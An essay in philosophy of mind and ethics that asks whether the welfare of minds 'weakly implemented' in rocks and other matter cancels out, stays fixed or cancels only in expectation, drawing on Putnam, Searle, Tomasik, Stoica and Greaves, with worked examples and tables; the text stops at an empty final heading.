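# Does the Welfare of Minds Weakly Implemented in Matter Cancel Out or Stay Fixed?

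## How a rock could be said to contain happy and suffering minds

An interpretation is a rule that maps a system's physical states onto the states of a computation. A system weakly implements a computation when it carries out that computation only under a contrived interpretation. Since the 1970s, several philosophers of mind have argued that a rock, a wall or a bucket of water runs every program if we can freely choose what its physical states represent. Anyone who accepts this and also believes that running the right program is enough for having a mind must conclude that every rock contains minds, some in agony and some delighted.

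A few writers have argued that the welfare of minds in matter should not change what anybody does, because the happy and suffering interpretations of the same matter cancel, because nobody can tell whether there is more happiness or suffering, or because the total stays the same whatever people do. Any of these would make that welfare *ethically inert*, meaning that it would make no difference to which available action is best. The arguments depend on how a rock could contain a mind and on how to add up the welfare of all the minds in it.

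### Minds as computations

Computationalism holds that the mind is literally a computing system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains. Hilary Putnam brought the view into philosophy in 1967. He proposed that a mental state such as pain is whatever state plays the right role in a system's organisation, through its links with sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. On this account, a mind could be made of neurons, silicon chips, or pulleys and levers, as long as they were organised in the right way. The problem about rocks needs only the claim that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. David Chalmers calls this claim the computational sufficiency thesis, and Shagrir takes it as his target in *Computation, implementation, cognition*.

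A physical thing has a computational structure only if its physical states can be matched with computational ones, and there is often more than one way to match them. Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count anything above 5 volts as a 1, and OR if we count anything above 2.5 volts as a 1. Neither interpretation is contrived. In his argument, Putnam takes this freedom of interpretation to its extreme.

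### Putnam's construction

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the computational view, and in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. A finite automaton is a list of states together with a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof in detail. Putnam's example had two states, but the method is easier to see with three. Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain*, borrows a three-state machine from Alan Turing that goes from Q1 to Q2 to Q3 and back to Q1. Bishop maps it onto a digital counter with six positions, but a rock would work just as well.

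We can divide the period from 12:00 to 12:06 into six one-minute intervals. At any instant the rock has a *maximal state*, which is its complete physical makeup. Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock are always reaching it. So if s1 is the collection of maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s6, no two of these collections share a state.

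| Minute beginning | Physical state of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | Q1 |
| 12:01 | s2 | Q2 |
| 12:02 | s3 | Q3 |
| 12:03 | s4 | Q1 |
| 12:04 | s5 | Q2 |
| 12:05 | s6 | Q3 |

For the rock, being in Q1 now means being in "s1 or s4", being in Q2 means being in "s2 or s5", and being in Q3 means being in "s3 or s6". The rock always goes from a state that stands for Q1 to one that stands for Q2, as the automaton's rule requires, and the other transitions also follow the rule. Putnam argued further that the earlier state causes the later one, since the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock fix how it develops. The construction relies only on the rock's states not repeating, so it works for any object whose states do not repeat and any automaton of this kind. It also works for several automata at once. If we label the same six minutes A, B, A, B, A,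 B, the rock has also run Putnam's two-state machine through the same physical changes.

A mind is much more complex than a machine that flips between two or three states. It takes in information that affects what it does next, so a program for a mind branches. Bishop removes the branches by fixing the inputs. Suppose a robot's program produces pain on some occasion. If the inputs are fixed to those the robot received on that occasion, over a limited stretch of time, the program follows a single unbranching sequence of states. Putnam's mapping works for an unbranching sequence of any length, given enough slices of the rock's history. Bishop reasons that if going through that sequence produces pain in the robot, it also produces pain in the rock. He intends this as a reduction to absurdity. Anyone who attributes consciousness to the robot must accept that, in his words, "disembodied minds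 lurk everywhere", so he prefers not to attribute consciousness to it.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made the same point about a wall. He argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecules' movements has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

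This reasoning leads to *pancomputationalism*, the view that every sufficiently large physical system implements every computation under some interpretation. Shagrir notes that this applies to brains as much as to rocks, so a person's brain would contain all possible minds. The view rests on the simple mapping account, a permissive definition under which a system implements a computation if its physical transitions mirror the formal ones. *Computation in Context*, like many other works, describes that definition as attractive at first sight but widely rejected. Chalmers requires that the transitions also hold in circumstances that never arose, a condition Putnam's rock may not meet.

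*Computation in Context* (2024) states the account in symbols: if the mapping f takes physical state p1 to formal state m1, and the automaton's rule leads from m1 to m2, then the system must go from p1 into some state p2 that f takes to m2. This condition does not limit how strange f may be.

### Counting every interpretation at once

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, accepts the conclusion that Bishop finds absurd. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) holds that all physical processes are computations and that consciousness belongs to computation as such. He recognises this as a kind of panpsychism, the view that mind of some sort is everywhere. However, he does not accept that every interpretation counts equally.

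His illustration, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, uses five gas molecules and a very small Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a table of rules. If only three squares have anything on them, five numbers describe the machine at any moment: the three symbols, the machine's internal state, and the position of its reading head. Each molecule stands for one of these numbers. At the first moment, molecule number three is at a certain point in space, and we stipulate that its being there means the third square contains a 0. We make similar stipulations for the other four molecules, then for all five at the second and third moments. With these fifteen stipulations, the gas has carried out three steps of the computation. The stipulations don't help predict where the molecules will go next, so a fourth step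 needs five more.

Gary Drescher calls interpretations like this "joke interpretations". The rule performs the computation, and the gas contributes almost nothing. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, one short rule about voltages applies to every part of the machine for as long as it runs, which is called *strong implementation*.

Tomasik's proposal is to choose no single interpretation as the true one, but to count them all and give the contrived ones less weight:

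value(p) = Σ_i V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i), where Σ_i w(p,i) = 1

Here p is a physical system, which may be any part of the universe over some stretch of time, i is an interpretation of it, and c(p,i) is the computation that p performs under i. V is the moral value of that computation, which is positive for a happy mind, negative for a suffering one, and zero if there is no welfare in it. The weight w(p,i) is how much interpretation i counts for system p. The sign Σ_i means "add up over all interpretations", and the second equation requires the weights for any one system to add up to 1. Tomasik thinks that consciousness is something people attribute to physical systems, and that the formula makes the attribution explicit. He doesn't think either V or w records a deep fact about the world.

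Tomasik considers several criteria for setting the weights, including how reliably the system follows the computation and whether it would have followed the other branches had the inputs been different. Simplicity is the criterion best suited to calculation. He suggests measuring it by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a million random coin flips has high complexity because generally no program can do much better than list them. For an interpretation, the relevant program takes in a full description of the physical system and outputs the matching states of the computation, step by step. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the interpretation gets a weight proportional to 2^-K, so each extra bit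 halves the weight.

Suppose a system has only three interpretations. Under the first, which takes 10 bits to specify, the system contains no mind. Under the second, which takes 12 bits, it contains a mind with a value of -100, and under the third, which takes 13 bits, it contains one with a value of +100. The weights 2^-10, 2^-12 and 2^-13 are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so scaled to add up to 1 they are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The value of the system is then 0 - 200/11 + 100/11, or about -9.1. If the happy interpretation had also taken 12 bits, the sum would have been exactly zero. Because a one-bit difference can turn cancellation into a net harm, it matters a great deal whether opposite interpretations have equal weight.

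Real minds would need far longer programs, but there is a limit to the length required. The definition doesn't require the program to use the rock, so a program that ignores the rock and computes the mind's whole history would qualify, and a joke interpretation never needs to be much longer than that. Even so, a mind that took a million bits to specify, surely far too few for a human being, could get a weight of around 10^-301,030 from such a program. Tomasik suspects, though he says he has not thought it through rigorously, that the weight of his brain's joke interpretation in a wall is similar in size to the chance, per unit of time, that randomly moving particles form a working brain.

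### Why the total could be large

People worry despite weights that small partly because the same rule that penalises contrived interpretations favours very simple computations, which occur everywhere. For example, any physical process implements an automaton that only passes from a first state to a second, because we can call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Tomasik points out that such computations might dominate the sum unless V assigns them almost no value, and he is willing to consider that they do dominate.

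In another essay on Reducing Suffering, he estimates how little sentience an atom would need for all atoms together to match all humans. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and the Earth has about 10^10 humans. If each atom had 10^-70 times the sentience of one person, the two totals would be equal, since 10^80 × 10^-70 = 10^10. With any more sentience per atom, the atoms' total would be larger. He attributes some sentience to atoms because simple physics faintly resembles behaviour. Two electrons repel each other, and if noticing and avoiding something is a crude form of pain detection, then electrons have a very crude form of it. He admits it is unclear whether repulsion is any worse than attraction.

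This comparison is about simple processes, not human-like minds under joke interpretations, though the two are easy to confuse. Both count for little in the formula, but for different reasons. An atom moving away from another atom fits a plain description, so its weight w is reasonably large, but its value V is minute. A human mind in a rock has the V of any human mind, but its w is minute. One may care about either case without caring about the other. A person who thinks that only complex minds matter can dismiss the electrons but must still consider the human-like minds in the rock.

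The figure of 10^-70 also does not carry over from atoms to rocks. As a weight, it corresponds to a penalty of about 233 bits, roughly the length of a 29-character message, and any program for a human-like mind is probably longer. One joke interpretation of a human mind for each atom in the universe would therefore add up to practically nothing. But Tomasik allows any part of the universe to count as a physical system, and there are far more parts than atoms, since a collection of n atoms has 2^n subsets. Unless some further rule discounts overlapping systems, each system has its own set of weights adding up to 1. So even if each interpretation has a small weight, that does not show that the total is small.

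### Three ways for the total to make no difference

Let W(a) be the total welfare in matter if people take action a. W(a) could be ethically inert in three senses, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

**The total is zero.** In this case, the happiness and suffering in matter balance exactly under every action open to people, so W(a) = 0 for each action a. If they balanced only today, an action could still upset the balance. Tomasik makes a weaker claim about simple physics. Before investigating, he expects processes that resemble aversion to be roughly matched by processes that resemble seeking, so he thinks happiness and suffering are about equally likely to predominate. The actual imbalance could still be very large in either direction.

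In a 2006 email, which he reproduces on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considered the argument that because people have no idea what it is like to be a rock, the expected change in the welfare of nonliving matter from anything they do is zero. He has since come to think that this argument is too hasty. If W(a) is the welfare of nonliving matter given action a, the claim is only that the expected value of W(a) - W(b) is zero for any two actions a and b. Total welfare might still be enormous in size. People might even know that it is terrible and have no idea which of their actions would improve it.

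**The total is fixed.** Perhaps W(a) is the same for every a. Tomasik suggests that the amount of sentience in physics may depend on the amount of energy, in which case conservation of energy would prevent anyone from changing the amount of sentience. The total could be fixed at any level, however bad.

Suppose that a town council is deciding whether to build a dam, and that it cares about the minds in the rock. If the total is zero, W is 0 with or without the dam. If the total is fixed, W might be -500 either way. If only the expected effect is zero, W might be -500 without the dam and either -400 or -600 with it, each with a probability of one half. A total that is zero under every action is also fixed, and a fixed total guarantees an expected effect of zero, but neither inference works in reverse. Only the third case allows the council to discover later that the dam would raise or lower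 W. If it learned that W would be -400 with the dam, it would have a reason to build.

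## The argument that happy and suffering interpretations cancel exactly

If a rule for interpreting a rock lets us find a person in agony there, it also lets us find a person in bliss. Replacing every bad experience in the suffering interpretation with an equally intense good one gives a *counterpart interpretation*, under which the same physical process implements a mind with the opposite valence. Valence is how good or bad an experience is for its subject. The rock does no more to produce one mind than the other, so the two should count equally, and their welfare adds up to zero.

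People usually make this argument in passing, as a reason to stop worrying about the welfare of rocks. No published version seems to list the premises and give the proof. The best version starts from Tomasik's weighted sum.

### The proof

For a single physical system, we can shorten Tomasik's formula to T = Σ V(i) w(i), where T is the system's total welfare and V(i) and w(i) are the value and weight of interpretation i. The proof needs five premises.

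1. The system's welfare is this weighted sum, and nothing else about the system adds to it.
2. We can match the interpretations one to one, so that each interpretation i has a partner i*, and each is the partner of exactly one. (An interpretation with no welfare in it may be its own partner.)
3. Partners have opposite values: V(i*) = -V(i).
4. Partners have equal weights: w(i*) = w(i).
5. The sum converges absolutely, which means that it would still be finite if we counted every negative value as positive.

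As i runs through all the interpretations, i* runs through all of them too, in a different order. Absolute convergence guarantees that the order doesn't affect the total. So

T = Σ V(i*) w(i*) = Σ -V(i) w(i) = -T.

The only number equal to its own negative is zero, so T = 0.

The proof fails without the premise about convergence. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs, and the first contributes +1 and -1 to the sum, the second +1/2 and -1/2, the third +1/3 and -1/3, and so on. If we add them pair by pair, we get zero. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, the sum begins 1 + 1/2 - 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 - 1/2 and approaches about 0.69, although every term still appears exactly once. Interpretations have no natural order, so there would be no reason to prefer either answer. This can't happen if there is a limit to how good or bad a computation can be, because the weights add up to 1.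 Without such a limit it might happen, since a short program can describe an enormous computation, and values could grow faster than weights shrink.

If the premises hold for every physical system, the total welfare of matter is zero whatever people do, which is the strongest of the three ways that welfare could be ethically inert. If the town council blasts the rock apart to build its dam, for example, the welfare in each fragment is also zero.

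### A case in which the premises hold

Imagine a sealed box that passes through three physical states, s1, s2 and s3, and then stops. Here are two rules for interpreting it.

| Physical state | Suffering interpretation | Happy interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | mild pain, -1 | mild pleasure, +1 |
| s2 | worse pain, -2 | greater pleasure, +2 |
| s3 | no feeling, 0 | no feeling, 0 |
| Sum | -3 | +3 |

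Putnam's construction supplies both rules, because the box never repeats a state and each mind's history is an unbranching sequence of three steps. Each rule is a list of three entries, so suppose they have equal weights. If they are the only interpretations, each has a weight of 1/2, and the total is -3/2 + 3/2 = 0. If there is also a third interpretation, on which the box contains no mind, and it has half the weight, the other two have 1/4 each and the total is still zero.

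The example works only if the box is sealed. If s2 regularly made a robot arm jerk away from a flame, "pain" would fit s2 better than "pleasure" would, and the two rules would no longer be equally good. The example also assumes two things that a defender of the argument would have to show for real minds. The first is that the happy interpretation yields a different computation with the opposite value, not the same computation with its states relabeled. The second is that the happy interpretation is exactly as simple as the suffering one.

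### Decoding one computation into another

Some of the matching has been proved. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that if thinking were computation, a computer running a single program would have many different, "possibly opposite thoughts" at once. He considers only whether a computer can think of a definite number, and leaves feelings aside.

Stoica begins with a device that has a knob, a switch and a pointer. The pointer goes to y when the knob is at b and the switch is at c, and to x for every other combination. If b, c and y mean "true", the device computes AND. Swapping true and false on all three parts makes it compute OR. Swapping them on the pointer alone makes it give the opposite answer to AND. There are eight such labellings, and Stoica holds that all are equally valid. Each consists of three yes-or-no choices, so by any ordinary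 measure of simplicity they would also have equal weights.

His main theorem extends this to whole programs. Suppose that a program keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier reading. Two runs that begin from different inputs then never pass through the same state. We can therefore swap the labels of the two runs' states at every step, and each state will still lead to the state that the program requires. This lets us reinterpret the final state for one input as the final state for any other input. The relabelling covers every input that the program might have received, so it also meets Chalmers's demand that the transitions hold in circumstances that never arose.

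Suppose the program simulates a person, and one input gives her a day of agony while another gives her an equally intense day of joy. Stoica's swap would turn each day into the other, and a second swap would restore the original. This is the kind of one-to-one matching the cancellation argument needs, but it doesn't show that the two interpretations deserve equal weight. A program also need not have two inputs with exactly opposite values.

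Stoica also wrote a program that readers can run. In it, two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. A coin counts as positive if it goes to one friend and negative if it goes to the other, so a fair split adds up to zero. The program checks only the split in which one friend takes everything, where the sum is 60. It then decodes that sum into the sums for the other 63 splits. In effect, the decoding subtracts twice the value of every coin that changes hands. If the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin move, the sum becomes 60 - 2 × 30 = 0, so that split is fair. Readers can check every decoded answer against a direct calculation.

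Stoica takes this as evidence that the machine carried out all the computations when it carried out one. He anticipates the objection that the decoder just undoes the original calculation and redoes it for a different split, and replies that he applies the decoder in a single step. But that step still uses the value of each coin that moves, and it performs the subtraction itself. He also concedes that getting every answer requires a separate decoding for each split, so the work doubles with each extra coin. If the answers were already in the machine in any useful sense, reading them should take little work, so this looks like a joke interpretation.

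That criticism doesn't weaken the cancellation argument, which already assumes that joke interpretations have some weight. The argument only requires that the happy mind be no harder to decode than the suffering one.

### The objection from human brains

The proof applies to any system for which the five premises hold, not just a rock. When a man has a kidney stone, his brain passes through a series of physical states, and a sufficiently free rule can interpret the same states as a mind in ecstasy. If the premises hold for his brain, its total welfare is zero, and it would still be zero if a doctor gave him morphine or somebody tortured him. The argument is compatible with his being in pain, but it implies that an equal amount of pleasure in the same brain offsets the pain, so nobody has a reason to help him for the sake of the welfare in his brain.

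The argument's defenders want to disregard the welfare of rocks while still caring about people and animals, but the proof would also rule out caring about people and animals. Most people will be more confident that relieving the man's pain makes things better than that all five premises are true, so they should reject at least one premise.

Stoica agrees that the ambiguity extends to brains. He thinks a brain meets the conditions of his theorem, which he generalises to continuously varying systems, because it stores memories and changes irreversibly. He concludes that the mind is not a computation. If it were, he reasons, each brain would contain a vast number of alternative minds, most of them wildly inconsistent. One might believe, for instance, that it lives on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. Anyone who finds her own mind reasonably consistent would have to be extraordinarily lucky.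 But this reasoning counts every alternative mind equally. If contrived interpretations get less weight, the ordinary interpretation of her brain could outweigh all the others combined, however many there are, and her consistency would not require luck.

One could instead deny that we may interpret a brain as we like. *Sergio Resurgent* (2015), a post on the website Conscious Entities, anticipates the objection that a code devised after the fact could make a body's pain and pleasure signals stand for a list of first-division players. According to the post, the meaning of such signals isn't optional, because it comes from the structures that generate them. If so, the ecstatic interpretation of the man with the kidney stone is mistaken. A defender of cancellation can't call the rock's happy interpretation mistaken, however, because the argument needs it to count as much as the suffering one.

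### Restricting the matching to joke interpretations

A defender can answer that happy and suffering interpretations match only among joke interpretations. We can write the sum as T = N + J, where N comes from natural interpretations, which are simple and track what the system really does, and J comes from joke interpretations. The matched interpretations in J cancel, so J = 0 for every system. For the man with the kidney stone, N is a large negative number, because he is in pain on one natural interpretation of his brain and in ecstasy on none. Morphine raises N, so there is a reason to give it. No natural interpretation of a rock includes a human-like mind, so the welfare of human-like minds in the rock adds up to zero.

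*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, gives a good reason to distinguish the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room from a rule that finds a computation in a bag of popcorn. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. The book determines what he does next, so it is part of the process that produces the answers. But the popcorn would behave the same way if nobody had thought of the rule, which the post calls an "off-to-the-side interpretation".

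The opposite interpretation of a person is less obviously a joke. The nearest published theorem concerns what people want, not what they feel. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including her biases. Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. She might want tea and pick what she wants most, or she might want to avoid tea and reliably pick what she wants least. In general, if we define the negative planner by -p(R) = p(-R), then -p(-R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour.

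Simplicity hardly helps us choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both components changes the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair by at most a small constant. A second reversal restores the original, so neither description of Ann is "the reversed one" in any absolute sense. They conclude that inferring a person's wants from her behaviour requires "normative assumptions", such as assumptions about how rational people are, which can't come from observation. Their theorem shows that a complete reversal need not be contrived, but not that Ann's brain contains an opposite experience. Someone who looked inside her head would have more to go on than her choices.

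Even so, a small difference in simplicity can keep most of a person's welfare from cancelling. Suppose that a brain has only two interpretations, of equal and opposite value, and that the happy one takes k more bits to specify. If each extra bit halves an interpretation's weight and the weights sum to 1, the net suffering is (2^k - 1)/(2^k + 1) of what it would be under the suffering interpretation alone.

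| Extra bits for the happy interpretation | Share of the suffering left |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Ten bits is little more than one typed character, and the small constant in the theorem could easily be that large. But the difference helps only if the mistaken interpretation is the one that takes more bits. If the suffering interpretation of the man with the kidney stone took ten bits more than the happy one, then under the formula he would count as almost entirely happy. So a defender who relies on simplicity has to show that it favours the interpretation people already believe, or add an assumption that does.

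The table also applies to rocks, where it weakens the defender's case. If the happy interpretations of a rock systematically took one bit more than their suffering partners, a third of the suffering would remain uncancelled. To get exactly zero by this proof, the defender must hold that the two interpretations of a brain differ in simplicity but that those of a rock never do, even by one bit.

The restriction also makes the argument less useful. Joke interpretations already have tiny weights, so cancellation is needed only if there are enough physical systems for their welfare to add up to something large. The argument also doesn't apply to the simplest processes in a rock, such as two electrons repelling each other, because they need no contrived interpretation. If these processes have any welfare, it belongs to N.

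## The argument that ignorance makes the expected welfare of matter zero

Even if the happy and suffering minds in a rock don't match one to one, one can still argue that their welfare gives nobody a reason to act. Consider a council deciding whether to blast the rock to build a dam. If it has no more reason to expect that the blast would raise the minds' welfare than that it would lower it by the same amount, it can decide on the basis of water and cost.

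### Rocks, sand and plants

In a 2006 email responding to "Utilitarianism and interpersonal comparison" by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, Tomasik asked whether even a small probability of panpsychism should upset people's calculations. The email appears in Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*. If every chunk of matter bigger than, say, 1,000 cubic centimetres were conscious, nonliving consciousness would exceed living consciousness by many orders of magnitude. Tomasik avoided this problem by appealing to people's ignorance of what it is like to be a rock. He recognized that people might also create new matter, but argued that they could not tell whether a new asteroid would contain more happiness or more suffering.

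The same argument appeared on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. In *Plant Pain?*, LJM1979 asked what would follow if there were even a one-in-a-trillion chance that plants feel pain. Arepo replied that if plants or grains of sand do feel pain, nobody can predict what causes it. Sitting undisturbed in the soil might be agony for them, and crushing them might be the only way to end it. Arepo recommended that people with no information "assume equal expected value to your ignorances", and concluded that the possibility of such pain should not affect what anyone does.

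Tomasik agreed about sand but not about plants, a distinction he said he had put to Ng in 2006. Nobody knows whether it hurts sand when children step on it in a playground. But if a plant can suffer at all, injuring it seems likely to make it suffer. Another user, Hedonic Treader, imagined a plant with parasites that represents the damage internally and sends a chemical warning to related plants, which then strengthen their defences. A third user, Ruairi, suggested that being eaten might feel good to plants, since it helps them reproduce. Tomasik answered that this applies only to fruit, and that many plants have thorns or toxins to stop animals eating them. Evolution gives people some basis for guessing what a plant would like or dislike, but they have no such basis for sand, which didn't evolve.

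Tomasik's email and Arepo's comment both concern matter that is conscious in some unknown way of its own, not joke interpretations. With a joke interpretation, we know what the mind feels because the rule specifies it. We don't know how all the interpretations add up once each is weighted. If the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, this is a mathematical question that we may never answer, because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Arepo's advice could still apply, just as a person might give even odds that a very distant digit of pi is odd.

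### When ignorance justifies even odds

Arepo's advice is a version of the *principle of indifference*. According to this principle, if a person's evidence doesn't favour any of several mutually exclusive possibilities, she should be equally confident in each. For instance, if all she knows about a coin is that it is about to land, she should give heads a probability of one half.

Philosophers have debated whether this principle can deal with the unforeseeable effects of ordinary actions. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that people know too little about the long-term effects of their actions for consequentialism, which judges actions by their consequences, to guide them. Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This changes when the two of them reach each later point on their way home, which delays or hurries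 other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then an effect of helping the old lady. Greaves thinks the actual effects are very unlikely to cancel out.

However, she argues that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, by a precisely corresponding route. Neither story is more plausible, so a reasonable person gives them equal probability. The unforeseeable effects then add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two actions, so the benefit to the old lady determines which action has the higher expected value.

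Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which many philosophers reject because it can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are red, blue, yellow and so on through n colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but denies that we should give up all reasoning of this kind. Medical statisticians, for instance, often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before they see the evidence. She admits that nobody has yet stated exactly when such reasoning is legitimate, but thinks it clearly is in the case of the old lady.

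Others defend ordinary decisions in different ways. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle has no independent defence but holds that practical rationality can't do without it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that we don't need the principle to set aside baseless speculation. According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and our ignorance of the distant future doesn't change that. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues from statistics that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. That last defence doesn't help with rocks, because nobody has observed how an action changed a rock's welfare.

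As with the book's colour, the probabilities for a rock depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If they are "mostly happy" and "mostly suffering", each gets a probability of one half. If they are "agony", "discomfort" and "pleasure", suffering gets two thirds. Even odds on happiness and suffering wouldn't be enough to make the expected welfare zero, because the possible amounts matter too. If a rock's welfare is equally likely to be +10 or -1,000, its expected welfare is -495. Arepo needs the good possibilities to balance the bad ones in both probability and size.

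### Which kind of ignorance matter presents

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple* because the reasons on each side are exact copies of each other. In *complex* cases, there are different reasons for expecting each action to have the better unforeseeable effects, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. These arguments aren't exact copies of each other, so a person isn't required to give the two views equal probability.

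Stepping on sand might hurt it or relieve it, and so might walking around it, so the two actions seem interchangeable. But creating the asteroid in Tomasik's email, unlike not creating it, certainly adds matter to the universe, so we can't swap these actions as Greaves does. For the expected effect to be zero, we have to swap the feelings instead, and treat a happy asteroid and an equally unhappy one as equally likely.

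This second kind of symmetry is easier to break. Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to have a welfare of +10 or -10. If happiness and suffering count equally, the expected value of creating it is zero. If suffering counts double, the expected value is (10 - 20)/2 = -5. Tomasik points out that moral views that give suffering more importance than happiness are already asymmetric, even when the two are equally likely.

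There are also weak reasons to think that matter's welfare is positive or negative overall. The attraction between an electron and a proton looks a little like seeking, and the repulsion between two electrons looks a little like aversion. But Tomasik also considers that any net force on a particle might be a sign of dissatisfaction. Some Buddhists would count both seeking and aversion as suffering, because both are forms of striving, and Schopenhauer thought of electricity and gravity as endless desire. On the other hand, Tomasik suggests that matter might on the whole "prefer" to spread out and cool down, in which case the slow death of the universe needn't be bad for it.

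If these comparisons count as evidence, the case is complex, because they point in different directions and there is no obvious way to weigh them. But it's reasonable to doubt that they are evidence. People pull a hand away from a hot stove by reflex, which doesn't require them to feel pain, so an electron's moving away is very poor evidence of pain. For someone who gives such comparisons no weight, the case is simple again. The border between simple and complex cases isn't sharp. Stepping on sand seems simple until someone asks whether the friction warms the sand and whether warm sand is better off than cold sand. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether.

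### A very small tilt and a very large stake

After moving towards a kind of panpsychism in 2014, Tomasik came to think that the argument he had considered in 2006 was "too fast". He now says that even a little more reflection might reveal reasons to think happiness and suffering in physical systems don't balance. He suspects that people who neglect panpsychism may be engaged in "motivated stopping", meaning that they stop looking for ways it could matter because they don't want to spend their lives helping atoms. In his own case, he thinks basic physics may have seemed too abstract for his empathy.

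The expected value can be zero today even if the council might later find an imbalance. If the council has no idea which way the discovery would go, it can still give even odds. If it expected to discover suffering, it ought to lean that way already. The more serious difficulty is that the odds have to be exactly even. Tomasik estimates only that happiness and suffering in physics are "about" equally likely to predominate, as judged by a median person, which easily leaves room for a difference of one in a million.

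Suppose the dam would give the town's people benefits worth 1,000 years of good human life. Suppose blasting the rock would either raise or lower the welfare of the matter in it by the equivalent of 10^12 such years. Let the tilt be the probability that it would raise that welfare minus the probability that it would lower it. The expected change in the matter's welfare, in those years, is the tilt times 10^12.

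| Tilt | Expected effect on the rock, in years | Expected value of the dam, in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1,000 |
| One in a million towards better | +1,000,000 | +1,001,000 |
| One in a billion towards worse | -1,000 | 0 |
| One in a million towards worse | -1,000,000 | -999,000 |

A tilt of one in a million means probabilities of 50.00005% and 49.99995%. Nobody could defend a judgement about the feelings of rocks to that many decimal places, yet here this tilt outweighs the benefit to the town by a factor of a thousand.

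The council could admit that its opinion isn't that precise, a response Greaves explores for complex cases. It would then have a whole set of probability assignments, some making a better outcome slightly more likely and others a worse one, so some would favour building and others would not. If an action is permissible unless all the assignments favour some alternative, the council may build or not. If an action is permissible only when none of them favours an alternative, both choices are wrong. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether building is permissible. Greaves finds this rule the most promising account of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

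The welfare of matter does not drop out under any of these rules. The council had a clear reason to build when the rock was left out, and it loses that reason once the rock is counted. Mogensen raises a similar problem for charity in a paper whose abstract Pablo (2019) gives in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. He argues that many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, are hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about decisions under this sort of uncertainty. Greaves herself is not sure that the problem is so deep. A rational person may simply settle on precise probabilities, and most people choose a job or a degree course under much the same uncertainty without feeling paralysed.

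The council could also question whether the stake is as large as 10^12 years. A million cubic metres of rock contain roughly 10^35 atoms, so each atom would have to gain or lose the equivalent of 10^-23 of a year of good human life. If each atom gained or lost only 10^-70 of a year, the total would be 10^-35 of a year, which is too small to matter whatever the tilt.

Tomasik offers two objections that he prefers to the appeal to ignorance, and both concern the stake. One is a version of the two-envelopes problem. Suppose you are undecided between a view on which the rock matters 10^12 times as much as a person and a view on which it doesn't matter at all. If you fix the person's importance at 1, the rock's expected importance is enormous. If you fix the rock's importance at 1 on both views, a person matters 10^-12 on the first view and infinitely much on the second, so the person's expected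 importance is infinite. Since Tomasik regards panpsychism as a moral attitude and not a factual hypothesis, he thinks there is no objective exchange rate between the two views. His other objection is that the argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of a vast reward outweighs everything else. People can invent any number of such wagers, and a new discovery can easily overturn any of them. These are good reasons not to base the decision about the dam on the rock, but they don't depend on the odds being even.

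### Whether it is worth finding out more

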